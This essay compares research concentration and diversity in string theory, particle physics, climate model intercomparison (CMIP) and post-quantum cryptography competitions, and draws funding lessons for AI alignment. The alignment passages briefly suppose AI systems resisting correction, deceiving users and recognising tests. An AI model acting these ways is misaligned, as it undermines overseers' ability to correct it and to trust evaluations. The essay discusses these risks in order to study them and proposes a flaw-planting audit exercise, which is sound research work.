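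Few physicists took much interest in string theory until 1984, when Michael Green and John Schwarz showed that it avoided a mathematical inconsistency that had seemed likely to rule it out. Sean Carroll recalls in *The String Theory Backlash* (Preposterous Universe, 2006) that a magazine headline described the result as launching a "bandwagon", and that theorists everywhere rushed to learn the subject.

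String theory later turned out to have a vast number of versions. Smolin (2005), a physicist who has worked on both string theory and a rival, loop quantum gravity, put the number at more than 10³⁰⁰. He added that the well-studied versions disagree with experiment, and that physicists know little about those that might agree.

String theory has so many versions that it can be hard to tell whether an observation counts against it. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which suggests that empty space has a small positive energy. Smolin wrote in his book *The Trouble with Physics* (2006) that physicists had widely understood string theory to rule this out. Polchinski replied that string theorists had made no such prediction, because they had not yet done the necessary calculations. Nine years after the discovery, in *Response to review of The Trouble with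 Physics by Joe Polchinski*, Smolin (2007) still stood by his account, though he knew of no particular theorist who had made the prediction.

### How large string theory became

The best figures on the field's size are counts of jobs. The physicist Erich Poppitz counted new faculty posts in particle theory, using a website where physicists share news of hires. A Physics Forums thread, *Sociology of Physics*, averages his counts for the United States and Canada over three-year periods.

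| Period | New posts a year | Posts for string theorists | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2001 | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| 2002–2004 | 24 | 8 | 33% |
| 2005–2007 | 23 | 6 | 26% |
| 2008–2010 | 13 | 2 | 15% |
| 2011–2013 | 13 | 2 | 15% |

String theory took about half of the new faculty posts at its peak, but only for a few years. The decline began before Smolin's book and before any LHC results, which suggests that fashion changed without either. But professors stay for decades, so the people hired around 2000 could influence the field long after departments stopped hiring more like them.

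The counts also depend on who qualifies as a string theorist. The physicist who blogs as 4gravitons argues in *Which String Theorists Are You Complaining About?* (2024) that Poppitz had to use his own judgement, and that most talks at the field's main conference don't use anything specific to strings. In this account, "string friendliness" has replaced string theory's dominance, meaning that physicists still respect the people who made their names in string theory, borrow their ideas and hire their students.

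Comparable figures for papers or funding don't seem to exist. While writing *Most of String Theory Is Not String Pheno* (2016), 4gravitons looked for statistics on how many people work in each branch of string theory and on their funding, and found that nobody seemed to collect them.

Surveys show much less agreement than the hiring peak might suggest. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,675 people, mostly readers of a physics magazine, for the best candidate for a theory of quantum gravity. String theory led the named theories with 18.9 percent, ahead of loop quantum gravity with 12.7 percent, but 28.7 percent had no opinion and 17.7 percent thought gravity wasn't quantum. Anyone could answer online, so the sample isn't representative. *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (Chen, Halper and Afshordi, 2025), conducted at a specialist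 conference, found similar support for string theory, at 21 percent, while 51 percent chose "other" or had no opinion.

### The charge and the replies

Smolin complained that young physicists had to work on string theory to get a job, whether or not they believed in it. First Things' *String orthodoxy* quotes his claim that in fifteen years American research universities had appointed only three assistant professors to work on other approaches to quantum gravity, all three in the same group. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit made a similar case in *Not Even Wrong* (2006).

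Duff attacked a newspaper's version of Smolin's claim, in which only three of hundreds of appointments had gone to people outside string theory. That version was false, since Duff's own department had given seven of its twelve appointments since 1990 to people in other areas. But most physicists outside string theory don't work on quantum gravity, so Duff's figures don't contradict what Smolin actually wrote.

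Woit's later writing suggests that string theory was only part of the problem. By about 2012, when he wrote *Latest from the Rumor Mill*, departments were hiring hardly any string theorists. He thought that departments, with far more good candidates than jobs, were still avoiding risk by hiring people in a few "hot" areas. If he is right, moving money away from the dominant theory doesn't make a field diverse, because departments may concentrate on something else instead.

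Polchinski thought the critics had mistaken a scientific judgement for a social one. In *Guest Post* (2007) he agreed that social pressures exist, but argued that theorists with very different tastes had each concluded that string theory was the most promising approach. Their agreement would be good evidence if they had reached it independently but much weaker evidence if many of them had followed a few admired colleagues, and an outside funder would struggle to tell which had happened.

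String theorists also argue that their rivals have the same chance to persuade people. Duff compares Smolin to a football manager who writes a book complaining about a more successful club, and thinks rivals should win the argument in scientific journals. He also says that the alternatives in Smolin's book don't make falsifiable predictions either. This point is strong, because it means nobody can show that physics would have done better with more diversity. But even with equal access to journals, a theorist who can't get a permanent job may have to leave the field before a rival theory is developed enough to compete.

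The most concrete defence of string theory is that it has been useful in other areas. When physicists smash heavy nuclei together, they briefly create a hot plasma of the particles inside. Polchinski reports that physicists could model some of the plasma's properties better by treating it mathematically as a tiny black hole in a space with extra dimensions. Duff adds applications to superconductors, quantum information and pure mathematics.

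Smolin accepts that the plasma work is important, but he doesn't think it shows that string theory describes gravity in our universe. The calculations use a simplified theory with symmetries that the real nuclear force lacks. He seems right, but useful tools still count as a return on the funding. It is harder to say whether equally talented people would have produced as much in another field.

### When the lack of a rival is evidence

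The philosopher Richard Dawid argues that physicists can have good reasons to trust a theory before any experiment confirms it. He gives three: they have searched hard for an alternative and found none, the theory explains things it wasn't designed to explain, and earlier theories from the same line of research turned out to be right.

The value of an unsuccessful search depends on how thorough it was. Suppose a funder begins by thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a good rival theory exists. A large, well-paid search would find an existing rival 90 percent of the time. If it finds nothing, the probability that there is no rival rises to

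0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 91 percent

A few people searching in their spare time might have a 10 percent chance of finding the rival. If they find nothing, the probability rises only to 53 percent.

If Smolin is right about hiring, Dawid's argument is weaker. When a field employs few people to look for alternatives, the lack of any is weak evidence that none exist. Even a thorough search can't show that the remaining theory is true, since all the candidates may be wrong.

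Woit, replying to Dawid in *String Theory and Post-Empiricism*, suggests that a theory without a decisive test can also be judged by a distinction from the philosophy of science. Philosophers of science distinguish progressive research programmes, which keep predicting new things, from degenerating ones, whose supporters mostly adjust them to cope with disappointments. A funder can apply this test without working in the field, though supporters and critics will often disagree about the result.

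### Five hundred papers about a fluctuation

Theorists can also crowd into one topic when there is something to test. On 15 December 2015 the ATLAS and CMS teams at the LHC reported a slight excess of photon pairs with a combined energy of about 750 GeV, some 800 times the energy in a proton's mass. A new particle could have caused the excess, and nobody had expected one at that energy.

Ten papers about the excess appeared the next day, according to *Lost in Math?* (2019), a review of a book by the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder. On 5 August 2016 both teams announced that the excess had vanished in new data, which meant it was almost certainly a random fluctuation. By then theorists had posted some 500 papers about it, according to Commissariat's *And so to bed for the 750 GeV bump* (2016), or more than 400, according to CERN's *ICHEP 2016* (2016). Either count works out to roughly two papers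 a day for nearly eight months.

The evidence was weaker than it first looked, because the teams had searched a wide range of energies. Physics Today's *Prospective particle disappears in new LHC data* (2016) gives ATLAS's result as 3.6 sigma, which means that chance alone would produce an excess that large at that energy about once in 6,000 tries. If an excess could appear in 150 separate places, the chance of finding one that large somewhere would be 1 − (1 − 1/6,000)¹⁵⁰, or about 1 in 40. ATLAS's own correction gave roughly that figure.

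In *After the hangover* (Resonaances, 2016), the theorist Adam Falkowski defended his colleagues, arguing that the measurement was simple, the two teams roughly agreed, and physicists had waited 30 years for a clue to what lies beyond their current theory. He admitted that the field didn't need 500 papers, and that so many papers citing one another make citation counts a worse guide to quality.

Physicists call this kind of rush "ambulance chasing". Backović (2016), in *A Theory of Ambulance Chasing*, studied nine cases from 2007 onwards and thought the motives were mostly scientific but partly ambition, because careers depend on citations. His model assumed that interest and untried ideas run out over time. It predicted only about 304 papers by September 2016, so the rush was probably bigger than past cases suggested. Fowlie (2021), in *Comment on "Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental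 Particle Physics Results"*, says that results that attract great interest and then vanish appear every year.

The episode did fairly little harm because the collider was already collecting more data. By August CMS had nearly four times as much as it had collected in all of 2015, and theorists could move on. String theorists had no such test coming. Researchers may crowd onto a lead just as eagerly in both situations, but without a test they can keep working on it for decades.

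### The long wait for the Higgs boson

Some theories are worth waiting decades to test. In 1964 Peter Higgs and others proposed a field that gives certain particles their mass. Their theory implied a new particle, the Higgs boson. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider announced its discovery in July 2012, 48 years later.

On his blog, Of Particular Significance, the physicist Matt Strassler recalls that the hints of the Higgs boson in December 2011 were comparable to those of the 750 GeV particle, and that he gave them only even odds of being right. More data later confirmed the Higgs boson and ruled out the 750 GeV particle.

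Physicists had good reasons to keep looking for the Higgs boson, an example that often comforts people whose theories lack evidence. In 1983, experimenters found other particles predicted by the same wider theory. Physicists also knew roughly which energies to search. They could therefore build a machine that would either find the Higgs or show that something was wrong with the theory, whereas string theorists can't yet specify such a machine.

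Survivorship bias matters here too. Physicists also waited decades for the LHC to test supersymmetry, which predicts a partner for every known particle, and its experiments haven't found any of the partners.

Polchinski's own example of patience is the existence of atoms, which was confirmed about a hundred years after John Dalton made a scientific argument for it. Smolin replied that this was a general idea, while detailed theories of the atom's structure found support almost at once; neither history would reassure a funder who needs results within ten years.

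### Theory about systems that nobody has built

Alignment research most resembles quantum gravity in its theory about AI systems much more capable than today's. Researchers can't test whether such a system would resist correction, for example, so they rely on argument and the judgement of respected colleagues.

But this theory is a small part of alignment. Silva counted about eight conference papers on agent foundations in 2025, while string theorists once took half of the new posts in their field. So untested theory is not crowding out the rest of alignment research. Prestige could still narrow the theoretical work itself, because one or two admired people in such a small group can influence what everyone works on, and no experiment would show it if they were wrong.

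Physicists can at least use mathematics to catch some errors. Polchinski says that many ideas fail when theorists turn them from words into calculations. Alignment theorists can do this for some claims about agents and goals, but much of their work is still only in words. A funder might reasonably prefer proposals that would turn an important argument into mathematics or into an experiment on existing models.

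String theory is a poor comparison for experiments on present models, and the 750 GeV episode is a closer one. If hundreds of researchers rush to study a surprising behaviour in a chatbot, they can rerun the experiment within weeks, so a false lead needn't last long. But the LHC had two teams checking each other and a larger dataset on the way, whereas none of the ten alignment papers in Navaie's pilot cited an independent replication. A false result could survive if nobody repeats the experiment, even when repeating it would be easy.

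Alignment theory also differs from quantum gravity in that it will probably be tested. Physicists may never build a collider that can probe the Planck length, but companies are already trying to build the systems that alignment theorists write about. The first clear evidence could come from a system that is already dangerous.

That gives theorists a reason to record now what they expect to see in each new generation of models, and which results would change their minds. Otherwise they may end up like Smolin and Polchinski, arguing years later about what a theory had predicted. The foundation with 20 million dollars could require these records from every theory group it funds. It could also give three of its half-million-dollar grants to groups with different basic assumptions, on condition that each group spends part of its time looking for mistakes in the others' arguments.

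## Climate model intercomparison

Climate scientists also make claims about things nobody can observe yet, such as the climate of 2100, and they have no second Earth to experiment on. Dozens of groups therefore build separate computer models, run them through the same experiments and publish the results in the same format. This arrangement combines some diversity with some concentration, which funders often treat as alternatives.

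### How a climate model works

A climate model is a computer program that calculates how the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land change over time. It divides them into a grid of cells, often about 100 kilometres across, and uses the laws of physics to work out how heat, air and water move between cells.

Most clouds are much smaller than a cell, so modellers add rules called parameterisations, which estimate the clouds' combined effect from the conditions in the cell. Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*, note that some parameterisations are based on well-established physics, while those for clouds and turbulence remain quite uncertain.

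These rules strongly affect climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Climate sensitivity results from everything else in the model rather than being set directly by modellers, and clouds are a major reason why it differs between models.

### The same experiments for everyone

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) began in 1995. Every participating group runs a small core of experiments with the same inputs, according to *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* (Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). In one, modellers suddenly quadruple the carbon dioxide and measure the warming. In another, they feed in the greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and sunlight since 1850 and compare the result with the weather records.

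Groups can then join any of about 40 further projects on particular questions, such as how sea ice changed between the last two ice ages. CMIP's guidance requires them to register their model and put its output in a standard format before they publish the data. Anyone can compare the published data.

Thirty-three groups from 16 countries took part in the sixth phase, CMIP6. Katzenberger and colleagues count more than 84 models from at least 43 institutes across all phases. The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), which coordinates the project, reported in 2026 that the first simulations for the seventh phase had begun. In May, Dingley and colleagues expected more than 30 centres to contribute and the first data to be available by the summer.

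The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, will use these results in its next reports. As of May, governments had not agreed when the reports would come out, so the modellers' deadline kept changing. In response, CMIP chose a few experiments for groups to finish early and asked them to start with two emissions scenarios at opposite extremes.

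CMIP lets each modelling group choose its own methods, such as how to represent clouds, but requires every group to run a common set of experiments. When two models disagree, researchers know that the difference comes from the models, not from different assumptions about future emissions. Most alignment agendas have no equivalent. An interpretability team and a control team usually study different problems on different systems, so nobody can compare their results directly.

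Nobody planned the mix of models, however. Katzenberger and colleagues call CMIP an "ensemble of opportunity" because it collects whatever simulations groups can provide. Some groups have decades of experience and large budgets, while others run adapted versions of other groups' models.

### How many models there really are

Pooling models helps most when they make different mistakes. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* that research groups share literature, parameterisations and ideas about how to represent the climate.

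*Climate model genealogy* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) found that most models in CMIP5 were closely related to their own predecessors, and that some also shared ideas and code with other models. The field had also made progress, since the new models matched observations better and the worst of the old ones were gone. *Climate Model Code Genealogy* (Kuma and colleagues, 2023) later sorted models into 12 main families by their code. According to the science magazine Eos, the study examined 167 models, and those in the same family tended to give similar estimates of important climate properties.

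Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, estimated how many independent models a set of 24 models from CMIP3 was equivalent to. They compared each model's simulations of 35 quantities, including rainfall and surface temperature, with observations from 1979 to 1999 to map its errors. Two models' maps correlate if the models are too wet in the same places and too dry in the same places.

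Pennell and Reichler then subtracted the error pattern that all the models shared and converted the correlations between the remaining errors into an effective number of models. This number would be 24 if the errors of 24 models were unrelated, and 1 if they were identical. For the real models, it was about 9 by one method and 7.5 by another. When they left the shared error in, the second method gave only 3 to 4.

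The lower figure may be more useful to a funder, because comparing models with each other can't reveal an error they all make.

The second method has a simple form when every pair of models has the same correlation *r*. The effective number of *M* models is then

*M* ÷ [1 + (*M* − 1) × *r*²]

| Models | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.3 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
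| 24 | 24 | 7.8 | 3.6 |
| 48 | 48 | 9.2 | 3.8 |
| No limit | No limit | 11.1 | 4.0 |

The benefit of adding more models has a limit, here 1/*r*², as in the formula for correlated failure in drug development. Pennell and Reichler found that one more model would increase the information in the actual pool by only 1 to 1.5 percent, compared with 4.2 percent if the models were independent.

Removing six models that had close relatives in the pool, mostly from the same institution, raised the effective number of models by less than 10 percent. Most of the similarity must therefore have been between models from different institutions. A funder who pays for more institutions may get much less independence than the number of institutions suggests.

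The estimate is rough. It ranged from about 3 to 15 for single quantities, and it is based on errors in simulating the present climate, which may differ from errors in projecting the future. The formula also squares each correlation, so it counts models with opposite errors as similar, even though averaging them would cancel some of the error.

Ignoring these relationships can noticeably change a forecast. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) estimated the chance of passing 2°C of warming in a moderate-emissions scenario. The estimate was 72 percent with 13 selected models and 85 percent with all 24 available models, which included several variants of the same ones. Similar models can also agree too closely. In *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, Jewson and Hawkins (2009) argued that the true uncertainty was probably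 wider than the spread between models, because the models shared defects.

AI models seem to be even more alike than climate models, which matters if alignment researchers use them to check each other's work. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026), sixteen AI models answered fifteen written cases that had no single correct answer. Their answers were about as varied as those of 1.7 independent models. The figure for one model asked repeatedly was 1.43, so the other fifteen models added little variety. These figures measure how similar the answers were, not how similar the errors were, so we can't compare them directly with the climate figure.

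### Hot models and the end of equal votes

Many CMIP6 models warmed much more than expected. Doubling carbon dioxide produced more than 5°C of warming in 18 percent of all CMIP6 models, and 27 percent were more sensitive than any model in the previous phase. *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) mentions changes in how models represent clouds and aerosols (fine particles in the air) as suggested causes.

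The IPCC had mostly counted each model equally and averaged the results. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022) calls this "model democracy" and explains why it stopped working. Studies had found that the most sensitive models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and the ones researchers tested on the last ice age had trouble simulating it too. A simple average would have included too many of these models.

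For its 2021 assessment, the IPCC used three studies that gave more weight to models matching the historical temperature record. It combined the studies' average with results from a much simpler model, tuned to the best estimate of climate sensitivity. The resulting forecasts for 2100 were between 0.2°C and 0.7°C lower than the unweighted average of the models, depending on the emissions scenario. *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in *Nature*, urged other researchers to weight models as well.

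*Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models* (Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues, 2022), a letter in the same journal, argued against the proposal. *Does discounting 'hot' climate models improve the predictive skill* warns that weights based on global temperature can mislead when researchers use them for rainfall or for the temperature of one region. A model that gets the rate of global warming wrong may still correctly predict where rain will fall once the planet has warmed.

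Both sides want to keep the hot models for some purposes. Carbon Brief recommends them for studying unlikely but severe outcomes. It also suggests comparing models at the same level of warming, such as 2°C, regardless of the year each one reaches it, so that researchers can use all of them.

The foundation could follow the same rule and keep some unpopular agendas without treating every agenda as equally likely to be right. But the IPCC could choose weights only because it had evidence from outside the models, including thermometer records and traces of ancient climates. Alignment researchers have no such evidence about very capable systems, so unequal weights would now mostly reflect the opinions of whoever chose them.

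### How past projections turned out

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) checked old projections against the temperatures that followed. They searched for every suitable paper up to the early 1990s, which limits survivorship bias, and added the main projections from the first three IPCC reports. This gave them 17 projections, the oldest from 1970.

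Ten of the 17 were consistent with the warming that followed. Four of the others predicted too much warming and three too little.

A climate projection can fail because the model is wrong about the climate or because its user guessed wrongly about emissions. Hausfather and colleagues separated these two errors by comparing how much warming each model produced for a given amount of extra heating from greenhouse gases and other human causes. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

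The best-known example is a 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues. The scenario they considered most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54 percent, largely because they expected more methane and halocarbons (a group of industrial gases) in the atmosphere than there turned out to be. Their model's relationship between heating and warming was consistent with what happened.

This is a good record, although "consistent" is a fairly lenient standard. A projection is consistent if its difference from observations could be zero, given the uncertainty, so a short or noisy record is easier to match. Hausfather and colleagues also calculated a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change, and the average was 0.69. One of the four authors works at the institute that produced the 1988 projection, but the team published its data and code for others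 to check.

Fifteen of the 17 projections date from before CMIP began. They came from single models, some of them very simple, so their success can't be due to CMIP's pooling. They more likely succeeded because even simple models contained the right basic physics. To achieve a similar record, alignment researchers would need comparable principles about AI systems, which they so far lack.

### Four decades of the same uncertainty

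If a growing number of models had steadily reduced uncertainty, the estimated range of climate sensitivity should have narrowed as more groups joined.

| Assessment | Range for climate sensitivity | Width |
|---|---|---|
| US National Academy of Sciences, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C | 3.0°C |
| IPCC, 1990, 1995 and 2001 | 1.5–4.5°C | 3.0°C |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2.0–4.5°C | 2.5°C |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | 3.0°C |
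| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4.0°C | 1.5°C |

The 1979 range for climate sensitivity relied on models from only two groups. By 2013 there were dozens of models, but the range was the same. In 2021 the IPCC halved the width of the range, even though estimates from the newest models varied more than those from the previous generation.

The improvement came largely from combining different kinds of evidence. A 2020 review led by Steven Sherwood combined records of warming since the nineteenth century, traces of much older climates, and studies of physical processes such as cloud formation. According to Carbon Brief, it found a 66 percent chance that sensitivity lies between 2.6°C and 4.1°C. An error in one kind of evidence is less likely to appear in the others, but they aren't entirely independent because scientists use models to interpret all of them.

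The table makes progress look somewhat slower than it was. The early assessments didn't attach a clear probability to their ranges, and the same numbers had much stronger support in 2013 than in 1979. Researchers also had to wait for the planet to warm enough to measure its response. More funding for models in the 1980s couldn't have provided those measurements.

Governments could act on a wide range of warming estimates because even the low end meant substantial warming. Alignment researchers disagree by much more. Some expect today's methods, with modest improvements, to work on far more capable systems, and others expect them to fail completely. If researchers still disagreed this much after forty years, their forecasts would give a company little help in deciding whether to release a system.

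### An intercomparison for alignment

Climate modelling and alignment research both make forecasts about conditions nobody has observed. Katzenberger and colleagues explain that climate modellers can't check a long-term projection in time for it to be useful, so they judge a model by how well it reproduces the past. They assume that a model that gets the past wrong will also get the future wrong, and acknowledge that the climate may change in ways that weaken this assumption. Alignment researchers similarly test a method on today's models and hope it will work on later ones.

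Extrapolating beyond tested conditions is safer in climate science than in alignment, because energy will still be conserved in 2100 and a warmer ocean will still evaporate more water. Alignment research has the further problem that a language model can sometimes recognise a test. Agreement between twenty alignment methods would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between twenty climate models, even if the methods were as independent of each other as the models are.

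CMIP's way of organising research may be more useful to alignment than its record of success. The foundation with 20 million dollars could pay one team to hide known flaws in a few dozen small models, and ask every group with a method for finding flaws to examine all the models. If the groups reported their misses in a common format, anyone could calculate how often the methods missed the same flaws. Ten methods whose misses had a correlation of 0.5 would count as about three independent methods.

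Such an exercise would let a funder partly measure the difference between groups' assumptions, which is hard to judge from a grant proposal. It would work only for flaws that people already know how to plant, and only for groups whose methods serve the same purpose. Theorists and control researchers would need separate exercises.

If the foundation also required theory groups to record their predictions about new AI models, it could score those predictions as Hausfather and colleagues scored climate projections. Someone who wrongly predicts that models will deceive their users in 2027 may misunderstand deception, or may have expected more capable models by then. Asking for predictions at several levels of capability would separate the two mistakes. Alignment groups could have their first scores within a year, whereas climate scientists waited decades for enough warming to score their forecasts.

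## Public competitions in cryptography

Cryptography is the study of methods for keeping data secret and proving who sent it. Like climate modellers, who run the same experiments and compare the answers, cryptographers test rival designs in public under common rules, but they do it by attacking the designs. They build much of their reputation by breaking one another's work. Like alignment researchers, they have to show that something bad won't happen.

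### How a cipher earns trust

A cipher is a procedure for scrambling messages with a secret key. Its designers publish everything about it except the keys that people will use. Other cryptographers then try to break it, often for years, and standards bodies adopt designs that survive. They depend on this process because, for almost every cipher in use, nobody can prove that no fast attack exists. Designers often prove that breaking their system would mean solving a particular mathematical problem, but they have to assume that the problem is hard.

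Cryptographers define failure as losing a game. In one common version, an attacker chooses two messages, receives an encrypted copy of one, and must say which one it is. Guessing is right half the time, so a design fails if an attacker can do clearly better with fewer resources than the stated limit. Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026), in *CryptanalysisBench*, point out that this makes practical attacks unusually easy to check. Anyone can run the attack against a fresh key and see whether it wins.

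Researchers also attack weakened versions of a cipher to measure its safety margin and track how close attacks are getting to the full version. AES, the most widely used cipher, repeats the same scrambling step for at least ten rounds. The best attacks take about 2¹⁶ operations for five rounds, which is trivial, and about 2⁴⁰ for six, which is feasible. For seven rounds they take about 2¹⁰⁰, which is far beyond any computer.

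### The post-quantum competition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose the encryption standard AES through a public competition that began in 1997. In 2016 it called for designs that would resist quantum computers, because a large enough one could break the methods people now use to agree on keys and sign documents. Nobody has built one that large, but choosing and installing new standards takes many years.

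| Date | What NIST did |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Posted 69 complete submissions for anyone to attack |
| January 2019 | Chose 26 candidates for a second round, some of them mergers |
| July 2022 | Chose four designs to standardise and four for further study |
| 2024 | Published the first three standards |
| March 2025 | Chose a fifth design, HQC, as a backup |

In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) followed the 69 original designs until November 2023. The list dates from before anyone knew which designs would fail, so it largely avoids survivorship bias. Bernstein isn't neutral, because he co-designed several entries, helped to break others and has sued for NIST's records. But he published his data and the reason for each classification.

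Bernstein counts a design as broken if published attacks show that its smallest proposed version is easier to break than AES-128, the version of AES with the shortest key. NIST estimates that finding an AES-128 key takes about 2¹⁴³ basic computer operations. He treats unclear cases as unbroken and warns that the true failure rates could be much higher.

| Group | Designs | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
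|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round designs | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of round one | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| – of these, chosen by NIST for round two | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| – of these, dropped by NIST | 20 | 2 | 10% |

(NIST's own list had 26 names because it merged some designs and included two that their authors had substantially changed. Bernstein leaves those two out.)

Attackers broke 21 of the 69 designs (30 percent) in the first round, some of them very easily. An attack on one, Edon-K, took less than a minute. That failure rate seems fairly normal. Bernstein had earlier estimated from the 15 entries in the AES competition that a new design had about a one-in-three chance of being publicly broken within a year.

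About half of the 69 designs that professional cryptographers thought good enough to submit failed within six years. If nobody had attacked them, all 69 would have appeared to work. Alignment methods that only their inventors have tested are in a similar position, so a funder should probably expect many of them to fail too.

### Why choosing did worse than not choosing

Of the 48 designs that were unbroken when NIST made its choices, 12 (25 percent) were later broken. NIST said that security was the most important factor in its decisions, so the designs it kept should have failed less often than that. Instead, it kept ten of the 12 that later broke and only 18 of the other 36, so 36 percent of its choices failed.

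Bernstein calculates that a random choice would have led to a result like this less than 1 percent of the time. But his figure is the probability that at least ten of the chosen designs fail and no more than 12 of all 48 designs fail, so it also depends on the total number of failures. Given 12 failures, a random choice of 28 designs would include at least ten of them about 4 percent of the time.

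Both figures depend on the failures being independent, and Bernstein acknowledges that they weren't. Four of the ten used the same kind of mathematics, called rank-based, and one paper broke them all. Another two had merged into a single design and also failed together. Counting each of these groups once leaves six failures among 24 chosen designs and two among the 20 that NIST dropped. A random choice would do at least that badly about one time in five, so the evidence that NIST chose poorly is weak.

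If the difference is real, one possible reason is that NIST favoured fast designs and that fast designs tend to be less secure. Another is that NIST's choices attracted more attackers, which would make the dropped designs look safer than they are.

A later result gives some support to the second explanation. Fluri and colleagues report that an AI model, Claude Mythos 5, found an attack on KINDI, one of the 20 designs that NIST had dropped. The attack exposed an error in KINDI's published security proof. Bernstein had counted KINDI as unbroken, so if the attack counts as a break under his rule, the failure rate among the dropped designs rises from 10 to 15 percent. Attention can't explain everything, though, because some dropped designs closely resembled chosen ones, and an attack on one would often work on the other.

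The comparison is also limited to the 2017 versions, although several teams later repaired theirs, and to an intermediate shortlist rather than the final standards. NIST kept inviting attacks after 2019 and dropped the designs that broke. The 33 include none of the designs behind the three 2024 standards.

This suggests that funders should be cautious about expert rankings. Removing the entries that attackers had broken cut the failure rate from 48 to 25 percent, and NIST's further judgement did not visibly lower it. The foundation with 20 million dollars might do better to spend less on choosing between untested proposals and more on paying people to attack them.

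### SIKE, and a backup with different mathematics

In July 2022 NIST kept SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, as one of four designs for further study. A few weeks later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that took about ten minutes on one processor core to break a version meant to be as strong as AES-128. A later attack broke a larger version in 11 seconds.

SIKE used isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves. Each side kept its map secret but published extra information about it, which the attackers exploited. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) notes that nobody has shown that the general isogeny problem is easy. SQIsign, another design that uses isogenies, is still in a later NIST competition.

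SIKE had been open to public attack for almost five years, with no known practical attack, when a single paper broke it completely. Attacks on AES, by contrast, have advanced slowly through the cipher's rounds. SIKE's years without a break were weaker evidence of security than they appeared, probably because few people knew the mathematics well enough to attack it. The cryptographer Matthew Green makes a similar point about public-key cryptography generally in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026). He thinks too few people have studied even its older problems for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

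The security of ML-KEM, NIST's main standard for agreeing on encryption keys, relies on structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In March 2025 NIST chose HQC as a backup because its security relies on error-correcting codes instead, even though it needs more computing resources than ML-KEM. NIST expects to finish the HQC standard in 2027.

A second lattice design would have been a poor backup, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that each kind of mathematics has a 5 percent chance of failing, and that each design has a further 4 percent chance of a flaw of its own. Two lattice designs would have a 5.2 percent chance of both failing. A lattice design and a code-based one would have a 0.8 percent chance of both failing, if the two kinds of mathematics fail independently.

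But a backup encryption method helps only if people notice that the main one has failed and have time to switch. Even after they switch, someone who recorded messages encrypted with the broken method could read them. Using both methods together would prevent this, but it takes more resources. Similarly, a reserve training method for alignment doesn't help if a company deploys a dangerous model without noticing that the first method failed. A different safeguard already in use alongside the first method might help.

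### The attack on HAWK

NIST is running a second competition for digital signatures, which show who sent a document. It started with 40 candidates in 2023 and had nine left in May 2026. The only lattice design among the nine was HAWK. In HAWK, the public key describes a square grid in a way that hides its structure. Anyone who works out the directions of the grid's axes can forge signatures.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack. The search took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Two AI agents developed the key idea together after one had rejected it as infeasible and the other had found a way to make it work.

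The attack completed a step that people had already identified. van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, had shown that an attacker who knew a certain kind of symmetry in the grid could halve the number of bits of security. Pulles was on HAWK's own design team. Mythos found a way to compute such a symmetry from the public key:

1. It used the public key to construct a smaller grid.
2. It searched this grid for its shortest vectors, one of which reveals the symmetry.
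3. It used the symmetry to recover a working key, with the method that van Gent and Pulles had described.

The hardest calculations now involve about half as many dimensions. According to *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, by Straznickas and Weis, attacking HAWK-512 takes at most 2¹⁰⁸ operations rather than 2¹⁵⁰, about four trillion times fewer. That is still too many for anyone to carry out, but it is far fewer than breaking AES-128 takes, so HAWK would count as broken under Bernstein's rule. Straznickas and Weis also recovered keys for a smaller version, HAWK-256, in a few hours on a single server.

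HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement, leaving eight candidates. Their website, Hawk, explains that the simple repairs, such as doubling HAWK's parameters, would make it uncompetitive with other lattice designs. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* lists four of the remaining eight as multivariate, meaning they rely on systems of equations in many variables. Rainbow and LUOV, two of the ten second-round designs that failed in the earlier competition, were also multivariate. The eight candidates may therefore offer less protection against failure than their number suggests.

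### How much faster AI makes criticism

Anthropic was describing its own product, but outsiders could check the result. The designers' withdrawal is strong evidence that the attack works. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* reports that another cryptographer independently confirmed the attack within hours.

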